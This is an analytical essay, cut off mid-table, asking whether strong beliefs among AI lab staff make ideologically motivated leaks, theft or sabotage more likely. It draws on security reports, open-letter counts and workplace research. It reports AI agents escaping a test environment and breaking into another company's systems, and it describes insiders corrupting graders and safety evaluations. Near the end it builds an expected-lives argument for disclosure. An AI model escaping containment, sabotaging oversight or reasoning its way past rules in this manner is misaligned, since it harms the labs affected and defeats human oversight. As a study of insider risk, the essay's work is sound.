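# Do belief-heavy AI lab cultures raise the risk of ideologically motivated insiders?

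## The claim and its terms

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Like banks and intelligence agencies, they have to trust employees with things that could do great damage if misused. Insider risk is the security term for the danger that a trusted person abuses such access. Some observers worry that AI labs are unusually likely to produce ideological insiders, people who abuse their access mainly because of a belief about what is right. Many people at these companies hold strong views on what AI will do to the world and how to build it, and someone who thinks an employer is endangering humanity, or hoarding a technology that belongs to everyone, may feel entitled to leak, steal or sabotage.

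### What an insider could harm

A lab's most valuable single object is the file containing its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy can run the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 experts for its study of weight security, called weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company because they combine everything that went into training. Its study cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and pays only to run the model, which at the time came to an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The size of a frontier model's weights helps the defender somewhat, because they take up terabytes and a company can watch for a transfer that large.

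Algorithmic secrets have no such protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some fit into a few sentences. Experts at the study's workshop said the attention mechanism behind today's language models is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Stolen weights give a thief one working model, but a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the computing power and engineers to use it.

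An insider can also do harm without taking anything. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) notes that employees often have access to training infrastructure, safety evaluations and security controls. Someone with that access could poison the next model's training data, corrupt the automated graders that score the model during training, or undermine safety research. Such sabotage may be hard to detect, and its effects could compound across model generations.

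### Insiders, breaches and the acts in between

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as someone who breaks the trust placed in them by acting in ways that could do harm. An organisation gives the person access to things it values, such as data, infrastructure, intellectual property and reputation, and the insider exploits that access or intends to. Fraud, leaking, sabotage, espionage and physical violence all qualify. The definition reflects a practitioner's concerns, as Martin formerly headed the British government's protective security agency.

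This definition is broad because it requires only potential harm and counts reputation as an asset. Read literally, it could cover an engineer who resigns and tells a newspaper that the company is reckless. A security manager may want that breadth, but using the definition to test whether conviction leads to wrongdoing would come close to treating disagreement as the offence. From here on, "insider" has a narrower meaning: a person with legitimate access who uses it in unauthorised, harmful ways. A breach is any unauthorised disclosure, theft or sabotage by such a person. "Unauthorised" describes the act, not the person's credentials. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, an employee with every right to know a technique still acts without authorisation by passing it to an outsider who has no such right.

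The acts open to an unhappy employee form a ladder:

| Act | What the person does | Breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal objection | Argues against a decision in meetings, memos or an internal petition | No |
| Open advocacy | Signs a public letter or campaigns, without revealing confidential material | No |
| Public resignation | Leaves and explains why, again without confidential material | No |
| Protected whistleblowing | Reports suspected wrongdoing through a channel that the law protects | No |
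| Unauthorised disclosure | Passes confidential material to a journalist, a rival, a campaign group or the public | Yes |
| Theft | Takes weights, code or designs | Yes |
| Sabotage | Damages or secretly alters a model, a training run or a safeguard | Yes |

Social scientists call objecting from within "voice" and leaving "exit". Both are open alternatives to a breach.

How bad the labs look depends heavily on which acts count as insider activity. In July 2026 employees of the American frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automated development of AI. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, put the number of signatories at 1,300. If open dissent counts, this letter alone supplies more than a thousand cases. If the threshold is unauthorised disclosure, signing the letter no longer counts. A threshold of theft also excludes leaks meant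 to inform the public, although those are the breach one would most expect from a person of conviction. Whether a contested case such as OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026 counts towards the claim depends on how the conduct is classified.

Any count of breaches depends on both the law and employers' own rules. Disclosing a memo may be protected whistleblowing if it goes to a regulator but a breach if it goes to a reporter, and the law on this varies from place to place. Under strict confidentiality rules, more conversations count as breaches, so two workplaces where people behave identically can record different rates.

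Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat employees who let something slip in casual talk or at a conference as a major risk. Including those slips raises the count of leaks but not the count of ideological insiders. Covert cases, meanwhile, are missing from every count. Martin and Mercer warn that organisations systematically underestimate insider activity because they mistake a lack of evidence for a lack of insiders.

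### Motives

Intelligence officers traditionally sort the reasons for betrayal under the acronym MICE: money, ideology, coercion and ego. Grievance against a manager or company is often added as a fifth. Writers on AI security use similar but shorter lists. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) name financial pressure, foreign recruitment and ideological motivations. Delaney and colleagues name personal grievances, misguided ideology and work for foreign adversaries. Foreign recruitment is a route to betrayal rather than a motive, since a foreign service may have paid the recruit, blackmailed him or won him over to its cause.

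Real cases mix these motives. An engineer might lose an argument over safety testing, miss a promotion and then send documents to a journalist. She may sincerely describe this as a matter of conscience, yet she might not have done it if she had been promoted. Calling someone an ideological insider means judging that belief was the main motive. The useful evidence is whether the person took money, who received the material, and whether the person had voiced the belief before the quarrel with the employer began. The person's own account deserves some caution, because conviction is the most flattering of the five explanations.

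According to Martin and Mercer, most known insiders became active after they joined, and deliberate infiltration is less common. An insider's beliefs at the job interview may therefore have little to do with why they acted. Martin and Mercer also call the evidence on the origins of insider risk "flimsy", and that applies equally to research on ideological motives.

### Three testable parts

A belief-heavy culture is a workplace where a shared moral or political view of the work drew many of the staff, and where they judge the employer by it. The claim that such cultures make the labs unusually prone to ideological insiders contains three separate statements:

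- (A) Unusually many lab staff hold commitments that can conflict with their employer.
- (B) Such staff commit breaches more often than comparable colleagues.
- (C) The resulting rate is higher than in other mission-driven workplaces.

Four groups come up most often under part A. Effective altruists try to find and fund the ways to do the most good, and a large branch of their movement works on risks from AI. Safety pessimists think that advanced AI has a substantial chance of causing catastrophe on the present course. Accelerationists want AI developed and released as fast as possible. Open-source advocates want models, including their weights, to be freely available. The groups overlap, and none of these beliefs conflicts with every employer. For example, a safety pessimist may be comfortable at a company that slows down when its tests go badly, while an accelerationist would be frustrated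 there.

Simple arithmetic shows how the parts fit together. Let *p* be the share of staff with such commitments, *b* the yearly breach rate among them, and *c* the rate among comparable colleagues. The overall rate is then

R = p × b + (1 − p) × c.

If *b* equals *c*, the share *p* of staff who hold these commitments does not affect the risk, so surveys of what staff think cannot establish the claim without part B. Suppose, for illustration, that half the staff hold them and commit two breaches per 10,000 people a year, while the other half commit one. The overall rate would be 1.5 per 10,000, which is 50% higher than if no staff held such commitments.

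The word "comparable" in part B matters because, if believers cluster in research posts with wide access, comparing them with everyone else in the company would confuse the effect of access with the effect of belief. Testing part C requires the same rate for newsrooms, defence agencies and other places where people work for a cause. Part C can be false even if A and B are true, because those workplaces also have many committed people. A high overall rate at the labs would not prove A or B, since it might only mean that the labs attract more spies.

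### Who makes the claim, and who disputes it

The claim appears in a mild form in the professional security literature. Gekker and colleagues drew up their field-wide agenda from interviews and a workshop with more than 20 people in industry, government and civil society. They warn that one compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes, and they list ideology as one way an insider might become compromised, but they don't say how often this happens. Both of their examples involve foreign states: North Korean operatives who took American IT jobs under stolen identities, and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China's benefit. They propose government-style background checks, which the experts ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance. The checks would cover finances, foreign contacts, criminal history, drug use,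 employment and social media, with no separate item for views about AI. Gekker and colleagues disclose that several of them work for companies that sell AI security services and stand to gain from some of the agenda's recommendations. The agenda supports the claim that ideology is a possible route to a breach, which is much weaker than A, B or C.

A bolder version of the claim comes from online forum discussion of AI risk. The argument is that staff at any large lab disagree about policy, especially about whether to release models openly, so some employees will always object to what their employer does, and that this raises the base rate of insider threats (how often such cases occur in a given population, say per 10,000 staff a year). The argument includes no figures. It also attributes the danger to disagreement rather than strength of belief. It therefore covers an open-source advocate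 at a closed lab and a safety pessimist at a lab that publishes its weights, but not fervent believers who all agree with management. If the argument is right, a belief-heavy lab could be safer than an ordinary one for as long as it keeps to the cause its staff signed up for.

The Stanford Review went further in an October 2026 article on effective altruism's networks. The article starts from a July 2026 incident in which experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then documents the careers, forum accounts, funders and political donations of people who spoke up afterwards. These are figures at Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, two nonprofits that supported the open letter, and at METR and Redwood Research, the two research organisations that investigated the incident. The article also covers Jacob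 Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning that the labs were gambling with people's lives.

The newspaper infers from these ties a "premeditated" effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Its best evidence is the timing. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his own statement, and three accounts, including that of Encode's general counsel, shared the statement within 15 minutes. This is good evidence that Coxon arranged publicity in advance, as people who resign in protest often do, but it does little to show that a single plan lay behind the letter, the investigation and the bills in Congress. People with the same friends, funders and fears are likely to respond to the same event in similar ways, whether or not they coordinate.

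The article describes no breach. The letter is voice, Coxon's resignation is exit, and the newspaper alleges no leak, theft or sabotage. The article also provides limited evidence on part A. Most of the people whose ties it traces work outside the labs, and it does not estimate how many of the 1,300 signatories are effective altruists. It also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for limits on the pace of development in a September essay, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed within hours. A belief that the chief executive publicly shares is a doubtful example of a conflict with the employer. Both friends and critics of the movement are concerned about insiders. Buck Shlegeris, the Redwood founder who features in the article, co-wrote the security agenda that lists ideology among its insider risks.

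Published rejections of the claim are scarcer. The nearest thing to one came out of a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to allow its Claude models to be used for lethal warfare and mass surveillance, after which the US Defense Department designated the company a supply chain risk in March 2026. The statute, quoted in JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a product. In court the department objected to Anthropic's access to "warfighting infrastructure", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, and Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security* quotes a passage about the company's "red lines". These passages are about a supplier and its policies, and offer no evidence of what individual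 employees believe. In any case, an employee who acted on those red lines would be siding with the lab, which is the reverse of the conflict in part A.

The courts have since disagreed about the designation. In August, a California judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In a separate case, a split panel of the federal appeals court in Washington allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its supply chain, and Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

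## What AI lab staff believe

Part A of the claim is that unusually many lab staff hold commitments that can put them in conflict with their employer. The best available count of such staff is the list of signatories to *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter of July 2026, although the letter was not designed as a survey and is evidence mainly about safety pessimists. The evidence on the other groups consists of conference registrations, public statements and the known ties of founders and funders.

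### Effective altruists

Many effective altruists judge a job at a lab by how much it lowers the risk of catastrophe compared with other careers they could pursue. Observers link Anthropic to effective altruism more often than any other lab. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in February 2026. That was more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker with roots in effective altruism.

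Thirty people would be about 1% of Anthropic's staff if the company had 2,500 employees, the figure Fortune gave in the week Anthropic filed for a stock market listing. A conference list leaves out employees who didn't attend. Transformer says that dozens of Anthropic employees, if not hundreds, have almost certainly taken a public pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. That is a guess, and even 250 pledgers would be only a tenth of 2,500 employees.

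Anthropic's ties to effective altruism (EA) are much closer at the top of the company. All seven co-founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth. Two of them, chief executive Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, have also taken the 10% pledge, and a third, Ben Mann, explained in a 2019 blog post why he identified as an effective altruist. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the organisation that became Coefficient Giving, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried, was an early investor, and VentureBeat reported in late 2023 that it had held a $500 million stake. The Amodeis have since distanced themselves from the movement. This history explains a good deal about who built and funded the company, but it is weak evidence of what an engineer who joined in 2026 believes.

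OpenAI's best-known ties to effective altruism (EA) were on its board. VentureBeat reported that all the outside directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had EA "connections" when the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023. "Connections" can mean anything from a career in the movement to a slight acquaintance with it.

The movement also steers people towards the labs. 80,000 Hours, a career advice service that grew out of it, has told readers that securing the most advanced AI systems may be among the most valuable work they could do. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer in 2023, spoke at an EA-funded security conference and helped run a book club for "EA-aligned" people interested in information security. VentureBeat also found strong EA ties among all five researchers behind RAND's study of model weight security, which Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient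 Giving) helped fund. One of the five, Sella Nevo, replied that effective altruists had until recently been among the few communities working on AI security, and that anyone with long experience in the field had probably dealt with them. His point is a reason not to treat contact with the movement as evidence of commitment to it. The number of lab employees who found their jobs through 80,000 Hours would be a better measure, but 80,000 Hours' advice does not include that number.

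### Safety pessimists

Many safety pessimists want caution at their own lab and regulation that would make its rivals equally careful, and some want development to stop altogether. They work at several labs, and a number of them have estimated the risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described leading researchers who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, gave a figure close to 10%. Mikita Balesni, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, in a post that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced.

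These people chose to speak, and their posts don't show what their colleagues think. A survey would be better evidence, and the nearest one is the 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. According to Fortune (2026), the typical machine learning researcher put a 5% chance on AI advances causing human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question was specifically about people losing control of advanced AI. The respondents came from the research field at large, so the survey doesn't measure what lab staff believe. But it suggests that a lab researcher who puts the risk at 10% is fairly ordinary for the profession, which bears on the word "unusually" in part A.

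The typical researcher in that survey counts as a safety pessimist if a 5% chance of catastrophe is "substantial", but not if the bar is 25%. The higher bar limits the group to people with much stronger views.

Someone who estimates a 10% chance of disaster from AI can still be optimistic about its development. They think disaster will probably be avoided, and may believe that doing the work well is the best way to improve the odds. In February 2026 Axios judged that most people at the leading AI companies remained bullish about steering the technology without damage to society or large job losses. That is compatible with the figures above, but it was a reporter's impression rather than a survey finding, and it came before the Hugging Face incident in July.

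### Accelerationists and open-source advocates

Accelerationists are harder to count than safety pessimists, partly because people who are content with a fast-moving company have little reason to sign a petition about it. Very few people at xAI, which SpaceX now owns, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. This may indicate accelerationist views among the staff, but it may also reflect who passed the letter around and what managers thought of it. Two months after the letter, Elon Musk, who runs the company, endorsed Amodei's call for limits on the pace of development, so xAI may not suit people who want no limits at all.

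Meta and the French company Mistral both built much of their reputation on releasing weights, so they are natural employers for open-source advocates. The clearest mismatch would be at Anthropic. In July 2026 much of the industry signed a letter in favour of open-weight models, but Anthropic's name was missing, as the software developer Simon Willison noted. Three days later the company published its own position. In it, Amodei warned that criminals and authoritarian governments could misuse powerful models, but said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights.

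Company letters are evidence of what management wants, but not of how many Anthropic engineers would have signed or how many people at Meta privately think releasing weights is reckless. The camps also overlap more than press accounts of a divided industry suggest, and one can favour both open weights and a slower frontier. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* noted that the pacing letter came days after the same labs had championed openness, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* listed Mistral among the signatories' employers.

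### Counting the signatures

Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) kept a copy of the list from launch day, 28 July, when it had 1,134 signatures. Of these, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The remaining 18 came from smaller labs, Microsoft and Amazon.

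The total later reached 1,386 signatories. One of them, Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, guessed that this was 8 to 10% of all frontier lab employees, which would mean the labs employed about 13,900 to 17,300 people.

The AI researcher Andrew Trask arrived at a much lower rate by dividing the signatures on the evening of 28 July by the number of people LinkedIn showed at each company. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, published his results:

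| Company | Signatures | Headcount on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The later signatures explain only a small part of the gap between 4% and Wang's 8 to 10%. Most of the gap comes from the headcount used. LinkedIn counts people who list a company as their employer, which can include contractors and former staff who haven't updated their profiles. Its figure for Anthropic is more than double the 2,500 in Fortune. Fortune's figure would put the share of Anthropic's staff who had signed by that evening at 22%. The company was growing, so the true share may lie between that and the LinkedIn-based rate.

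Using Fortune's figure in the table cuts the combined headcount to about 23,200. All 1,386 signatures, including those from companies outside the table, would then come to 6% of that headcount, still below Wang's range. Her guess could be right if she meant only the people who build and test frontier models. But it is hard to decide whom to count at Google and Meta, where most employees don't work on such models. Some of Google's signatories work in its cloud business. If they are counted, their thousands of cloud colleagues should be too, and Google's rate falls well below 2%.

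A reasonable estimate is therefore that 4 to 10% of frontier lab staff signed, with a much higher share at Anthropic than at the other labs.

### Who signed

The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind and several Anthropic co-founders. thezvi observed that far more than 4% of the industry's biggest names had signed. Senior people's wide access would make them dangerous insiders, but they also have the most power to change a company's course openly.

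Technical staff appear to dominate the list, but it is a poor basis for comparing professions. Many signatories gave only an employer. Among those who gave a job title, the most common was "Member of Technical Staff", which labs use for both researchers and engineers. Recruiters, salespeople, programme managers, an economist and a content producer also signed. The list has no headcounts by occupation, so it can't be used to work out whether researchers were more likely to sign than recruiters. A company's overall signing rate can also hide large differences between teams, since most of a safety team might sign and almost nobody in sales.

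The high rate at Anthropic fits what visitors say about the company. The journalist Manthorpe, in *Notes on Anthropic*, described an "unusually strong corporate culture" even by the standards of technology companies. Amodei told an interviewer in February 2026 that he spends a third of his time, perhaps 40%, keeping that culture good, so he presumably doesn't expect new staff to arrive already sharing all of the company's convictions.

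### What a signature means

A signature on the letter is good evidence that someone wanted governments to be able to slow AI development in future, but much weaker evidence that they were pessimistic about safety. The organisers chose wording that people with different views of the risk could accept, and they asked for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could cover both models breaking out of test environments and the end of humanity. thezvi, who supported the letter, agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought the ambiguity was wise.

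The comments that some signatories left show that they held a wide range of views and were not all safety pessimists. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and said that people had to coordinate to survive. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed without knowing whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. Another OpenAI employee said she was not in favour of stopping and reassured her accelerationist followers that she would fight any permanent pause.

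People who didn't sign may still have been concerned. Some will have been on holiday or disliked petitions, and some may have agreed with Soares that the text was too mild. The true share of safety pessimists could therefore be higher or lower than 4 to 10%.

Social pressure could have raised or lowered the number of signatories. At Anthropic, where the chief executive's name was near the top, signing carried little risk and might even have pleased a manager. Staff at Google and Meta had no such assurance. Google told Bloomberg only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*), and Meta declined to comment (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Part of the gap between Anthropic's rate and Google's may therefore reflect how safe people felt rather than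 what they believed. On launch day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have feared their employer or strangers online.

AIWI, a nonprofit that works on legal protection for AI employees, has invited staff at six labs to take an anonymous survey it is running with Coventry University. The questions cover what concerns staff might raise, what stops them and which channels they would use. The answers could be valuable for understanding how staff speak up, but they will be less useful for estimating how many staff are believers, because participation is voluntary and people with a complaint have more reason to take part.

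### Pay and the work itself

On any of these headcounts, roughly 80% or more of Anthropic employees did not sign, nor did well over 90% of those at OpenAI and Google. Many of them presumably took the job for ordinary reasons, such as pay, interesting problems and talented colleagues. The sums are large. In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares. Buyers reportedly struggled to find sellers, which Transformer put down to staff believing that the market still undervalued the company. An employee might keep the shares because they expect AI to transform the world, or simply because they expect the price to rise.

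The same person can also have both kinds of motive. A pledger who gives away a tenth of a very large income has both a financial and a moral reason to stay. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder. He plainly enjoyed looking for them, so dividing staff into believers and careerists would misdescribe people like him.

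### Beliefs the employer shares and beliefs it opposes

A believer has a motive for a breach only if they are in conflict with their employer, and most people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had no obvious conflict over what it asked for. About 76% of the launch-day signatures came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both supported the letter's aim as companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language.

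In other letters, staff have opposed their employers more directly, but fewer people signed. In 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter known as "Right to Warn". They objected that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns to anyone but the companies. The Hill counted 13 signatories, six of them anonymous. That count is a poor measure of how many colleagues shared their view, since the confidentiality agreements also made signing risky. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, described a government-commissioned report from the same year whose co-author said the level of concern among lab workers was hard to overstate.

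The disputes over military use in 2026 produced a larger protest. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging limits on military AI while both companies were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* quotes their call for "shared understanding and solidarity" in the face of government pressure. These signatories had a more plausible quarrel with management than most of those who backed pacing. But their objection doesn't depend on any of the four sets of beliefs, since a person can refuse to help build weapons without having an opinion on extinction, open weights or effective charity. Counting only the four groups would therefore leave out some of the staff with the clearest grounds for conflict.

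Staff can also come into conflict with their lab without changing their own minds. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), Altman urged Congress in 2023 to introduce federal licensing for AI, and in 2025 he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership. By July 2026 he was discussing with the White House the need to slow down. A safety pessimist at OpenAI whose opinions stayed the same throughout would have agreed with the chief executive at first, then disagreed with him, then agreed with him more again. A large company may also have no single position for staff to agree with. An earlier edition, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025), found that Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discussed extreme risks in interviews while the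 leaders of its parent company, Google, did not.

Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, was open about his conflict with the company. He wrote that he was unhappy with much of what it did and very happy that it allowed him to say so. There is no count of how many colleagues felt the same, but that number matters more than the number of believers. Suppose that 10% of a hypothetical lab's staff are safety pessimists, and one in five of them thinks the company is failing on safety. Then 2% of the staff have a belief that conflicts with their employer. If the company drops a safety commitment and the proportion of pessimists who think it is failing rises to half, that 2% becomes 5%, even though the lab has hired nobody new and the pessimists are no more pessimistic.

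## How strong commitment could lead to a breach

Part B of the claim is that committed staff commit breaches more often than comparable colleagues. Without breach rates for the two groups, the case for it depends on a plausible route from commitment to breach:

1. A person joins a lab because of its stated cause.
2. They come to believe that the lab has promised to serve that cause in return for their work.
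3. They conclude that the lab has betrayed it.
4. They judge that preventing the resulting harm matters more than the rules on confidentiality and access.
5. People outside the lab encourage or support them.
6. Their job gives them access to something worth disclosing, taking or damaging.

People can leave this route at any point. In a hypothetical lab with 3,000 employees, 300 joined for the cause, and one in five of those, or 60 people, thinks the lab has betrayed the cause. If one in 20 of the 60 would break serious rules as a result, that leaves three people, and if one of the three has useful access, the lab has one likely insider. Changing "one in 20" to "one in 200" cuts the expected number of insiders to 0.1. The size of the risk therefore depends heavily on how often a sense of betrayal leads to serious rule-breaking, and the evidence is weakest on that point.

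### The ideological contract

Management researchers use the term "psychological contract" for the unwritten promises that employees believe their employer has made. For years they mainly studied transactional promises, such as pay and safe working conditions, and relational promises, such as career support and job security. *Violations of principle* (Thompson and Bunderson, 2003) proposed adding "ideological currency", meaning commitment to a cause. In an ideological contract, employees believe their employer has promised to serve a stated cause in return for their work. Because this contract exists only in employees' minds, managers can break it without knowing they made it.

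The promise often begins at recruitment. Nielsen, Sharma and Goering (2025) explain in *Impact, Interrupted* that employers advertise lofty mission statements to applicants and repeat the message once they have joined. Some recruits cared about the cause long before they applied. None of this is unique to AI labs. Nielsen and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which the average employee agreed that their employer had obligations to a cause. If labs are unusual, it must be because their staff believe the promise more strongly or think more depends on it.

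Researchers in this field call an employer's broken promise a "breach" of contract. "Betrayal" is clearer here because it can't be confused with a breach by an employee. Thompson and Bunderson argue that staff perceive a betrayal when the organisation abandons the cause or lets other interests dilute it. A safety pessimist might see a betrayal if a lab shortens safety testing to meet a release date, and an open-source advocate might see one if it stops publishing weights.

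Employees who don't get a promised pay rise are the victims of the broken promise, and they tend to get even by working less, leaving or retaliating. Deng, Coyle-Shapiro and colleagues (2022) explain in *Serving the cause when my organization does not* why people may react differently when the organization betrays a cause. When a hospital neglects public health, the victims are patients, and a doctor who leaves for a better-paid job does nothing to help them. The betrayal also threatens the doctor's view of herself as a good person, because her own work supports the hospital. Thompson and Bunderson therefore expected some employees to work harder to "rectify the violation on moral grounds".

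A nurse may try to rectify the violation by staying late with a patient. A lab researcher who thinks the public is in danger can't help the people affected as directly. She could do more safety work or argue her case internally, but she could also see a leak as the way to rectify the violation. The theory predicts that she will try to serve the cause, but not that she will stay within the rules.

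### How staff respond to betrayal

Deng and colleagues tested the theory on 362 doctors and nurses at a large public hospital in China. The staff answered three questionnaires, three to four weeks apart, and 129 supervisors rated their behaviour. Staff who thought the hospital had betrayed its medical mission brooded more about this. Those who brooded more also reflected more on their professional values, and those who reflected more gave patients more voluntary extra help.

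The effect was tiny. On five-point scales, each point of perceived betrayal was associated with 0.30 more points of brooding, each point of brooding with 0.09 more points of reflection, and each point of reflection with 0.13 more points of extra help. Multiplying these gives about 0.0035 points of extra help for each point of perceived betrayal. The effect was stronger among staff who identified closely with their profession.

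The hospital survey is also less reassuring about hostility than its main result suggests. Deng and colleagues asked staff whether they agreed with statements such as "I wish something bad would happen to this hospital". Few did, and the average score was 1.21 out of 5. But hostility correlated more strongly with betrayal of the mission (0.20) than with broken promises about pay (0.11) or support (0.13). When Deng and colleagues controlled for the other broken promises, the estimated link between betrayal and hostility was still positive but no longer statistically significant.

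Nielsen and colleagues found a more negative reaction. They asked 1,491 working graduates of an American university whether their employer stopped them from doing as much good as they could. Those who said yes were more likely to think their employer was neglecting its cause, and people who thought so reported slightly more counterproductive behaviour. A fall of one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread) in how well the employer kept its ideological promises went with a rise of 0.12 standard deviations in such behaviour. The questions covered mild behaviour, such as putting in little effort, ignoring a boss's instructions, daydreaming or stopping work early, but not leaks, theft or sabotage.

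Only 2% of the graduates invited took part. Unlike Deng and colleagues, Nielsen and colleagues didn't separate ideological promises from promises about pay and support, so some of the slacking may reflect general unhappiness at work.

The two results can both be true, since a nurse might give more to her patients while giving less to her hospital. A person who leaks for a cause also gives more to the cause and less to the employer, so the combination fits part B. But the effects are small, and daydreaming is very different from stealing model weights. A betrayed employee's reaction might also depend on which kind of obligation the employer broke. Bunderson argued in *How work ideologies shape the psychological contracts of professional employees* that doctors respond differently when a hospital fails in its professional obligations than when it fails in its administrative ones. By analogy,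 a safety researcher may tolerate a broken promise about office space but not one about safety tests.

### Moral conviction and rule-breaking

A moral conviction is an attitude that a person sees as a matter of fundamental right and wrong. Not every strong opinion is a moral conviction. An engineer can care intensely about a programming language without thinking that people who prefer another are doing wrong. According to *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021), people experience their moral convictions as universally and objectively true, and authorities and peers have comparatively little influence on those convictions.

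This matters for a lab because it usually tries persuasion first when an employee dissents. A manager explains the decision, and colleagues say they can live with it. Neither is likely to change the mind of an employee who holds the opposite view as a moral conviction. She may still obey, because people often follow rules they think are wrong. Research also links moral conviction to voting, protest and activism, which are all lawful, so someone with strong convictions may be more likely to sign an open letter but no more likely to steal anything.

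In *Moral spillovers*, Mullen and Nadler (2008) looked for a link between strong moral attitudes and rule-breaking. In one of their two experiments, people with and without a strong moral attitude on an issue read about a legal trial. The verdict supported their attitude, opposed it or had nothing to do with it. When the verdict opposed their attitude, people thought the outcome less fair and were angrier than when it supported it. They were also more likely to keep a pen that the researchers had lent them.

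Keeping a pen doesn't advance any cause, so the result suggests that moral anger can weaken a person's respect for rules in general, which is different from breaking one particular rule to prevent a harm. The experiment also involved strangers and a trivial object. A lab employee who discloses secrets risks her career, friendships and possibly prosecution, so she has reasons to stop that the participants didn't have.

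How a person reasons about ethics may also matter. *Rules or Consequences?* describes three studies of how one ethical or unethical act affects the next. People thinking in terms of outcomes tended to behave worse after a good act and better after a bad one, while people thinking in terms of rules tended to be consistent. An employee who judges acts by their outcomes might therefore feel that years of useful safety work entitle her to break a rule. This is a speculative extension of the research, and the same tendency would also lead her to make amends after a lapse.

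### A calculation that favours disclosure

An employee can also arrive at a breach by arithmetic, without feeling angry at all. Suppose he thinks that disclosing a document would cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million. About 8 billion people are alive, so he multiplies:

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 expected lives.

The expected number of lives saved is an average over possible outcomes. If a disclosure has a one-in-a-million chance of saving all 8 billion people and otherwise saves nobody, it saves 8,000 lives on average. A confidentiality agreement looks unimportant compared with 8,000 lives.

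The calculation is valid as far as it goes, but it includes only the benefit, and it assumes that he is right about the facts and that nobody else would act. A fuller version is

V = N × (q × (1 − s) × g − h − t),

where V is the expected number of lives saved and N is the 8 billion people alive. The other quantities are below, with values invented for illustration:

| Quantity | Meaning | Value |
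|---|---|---|
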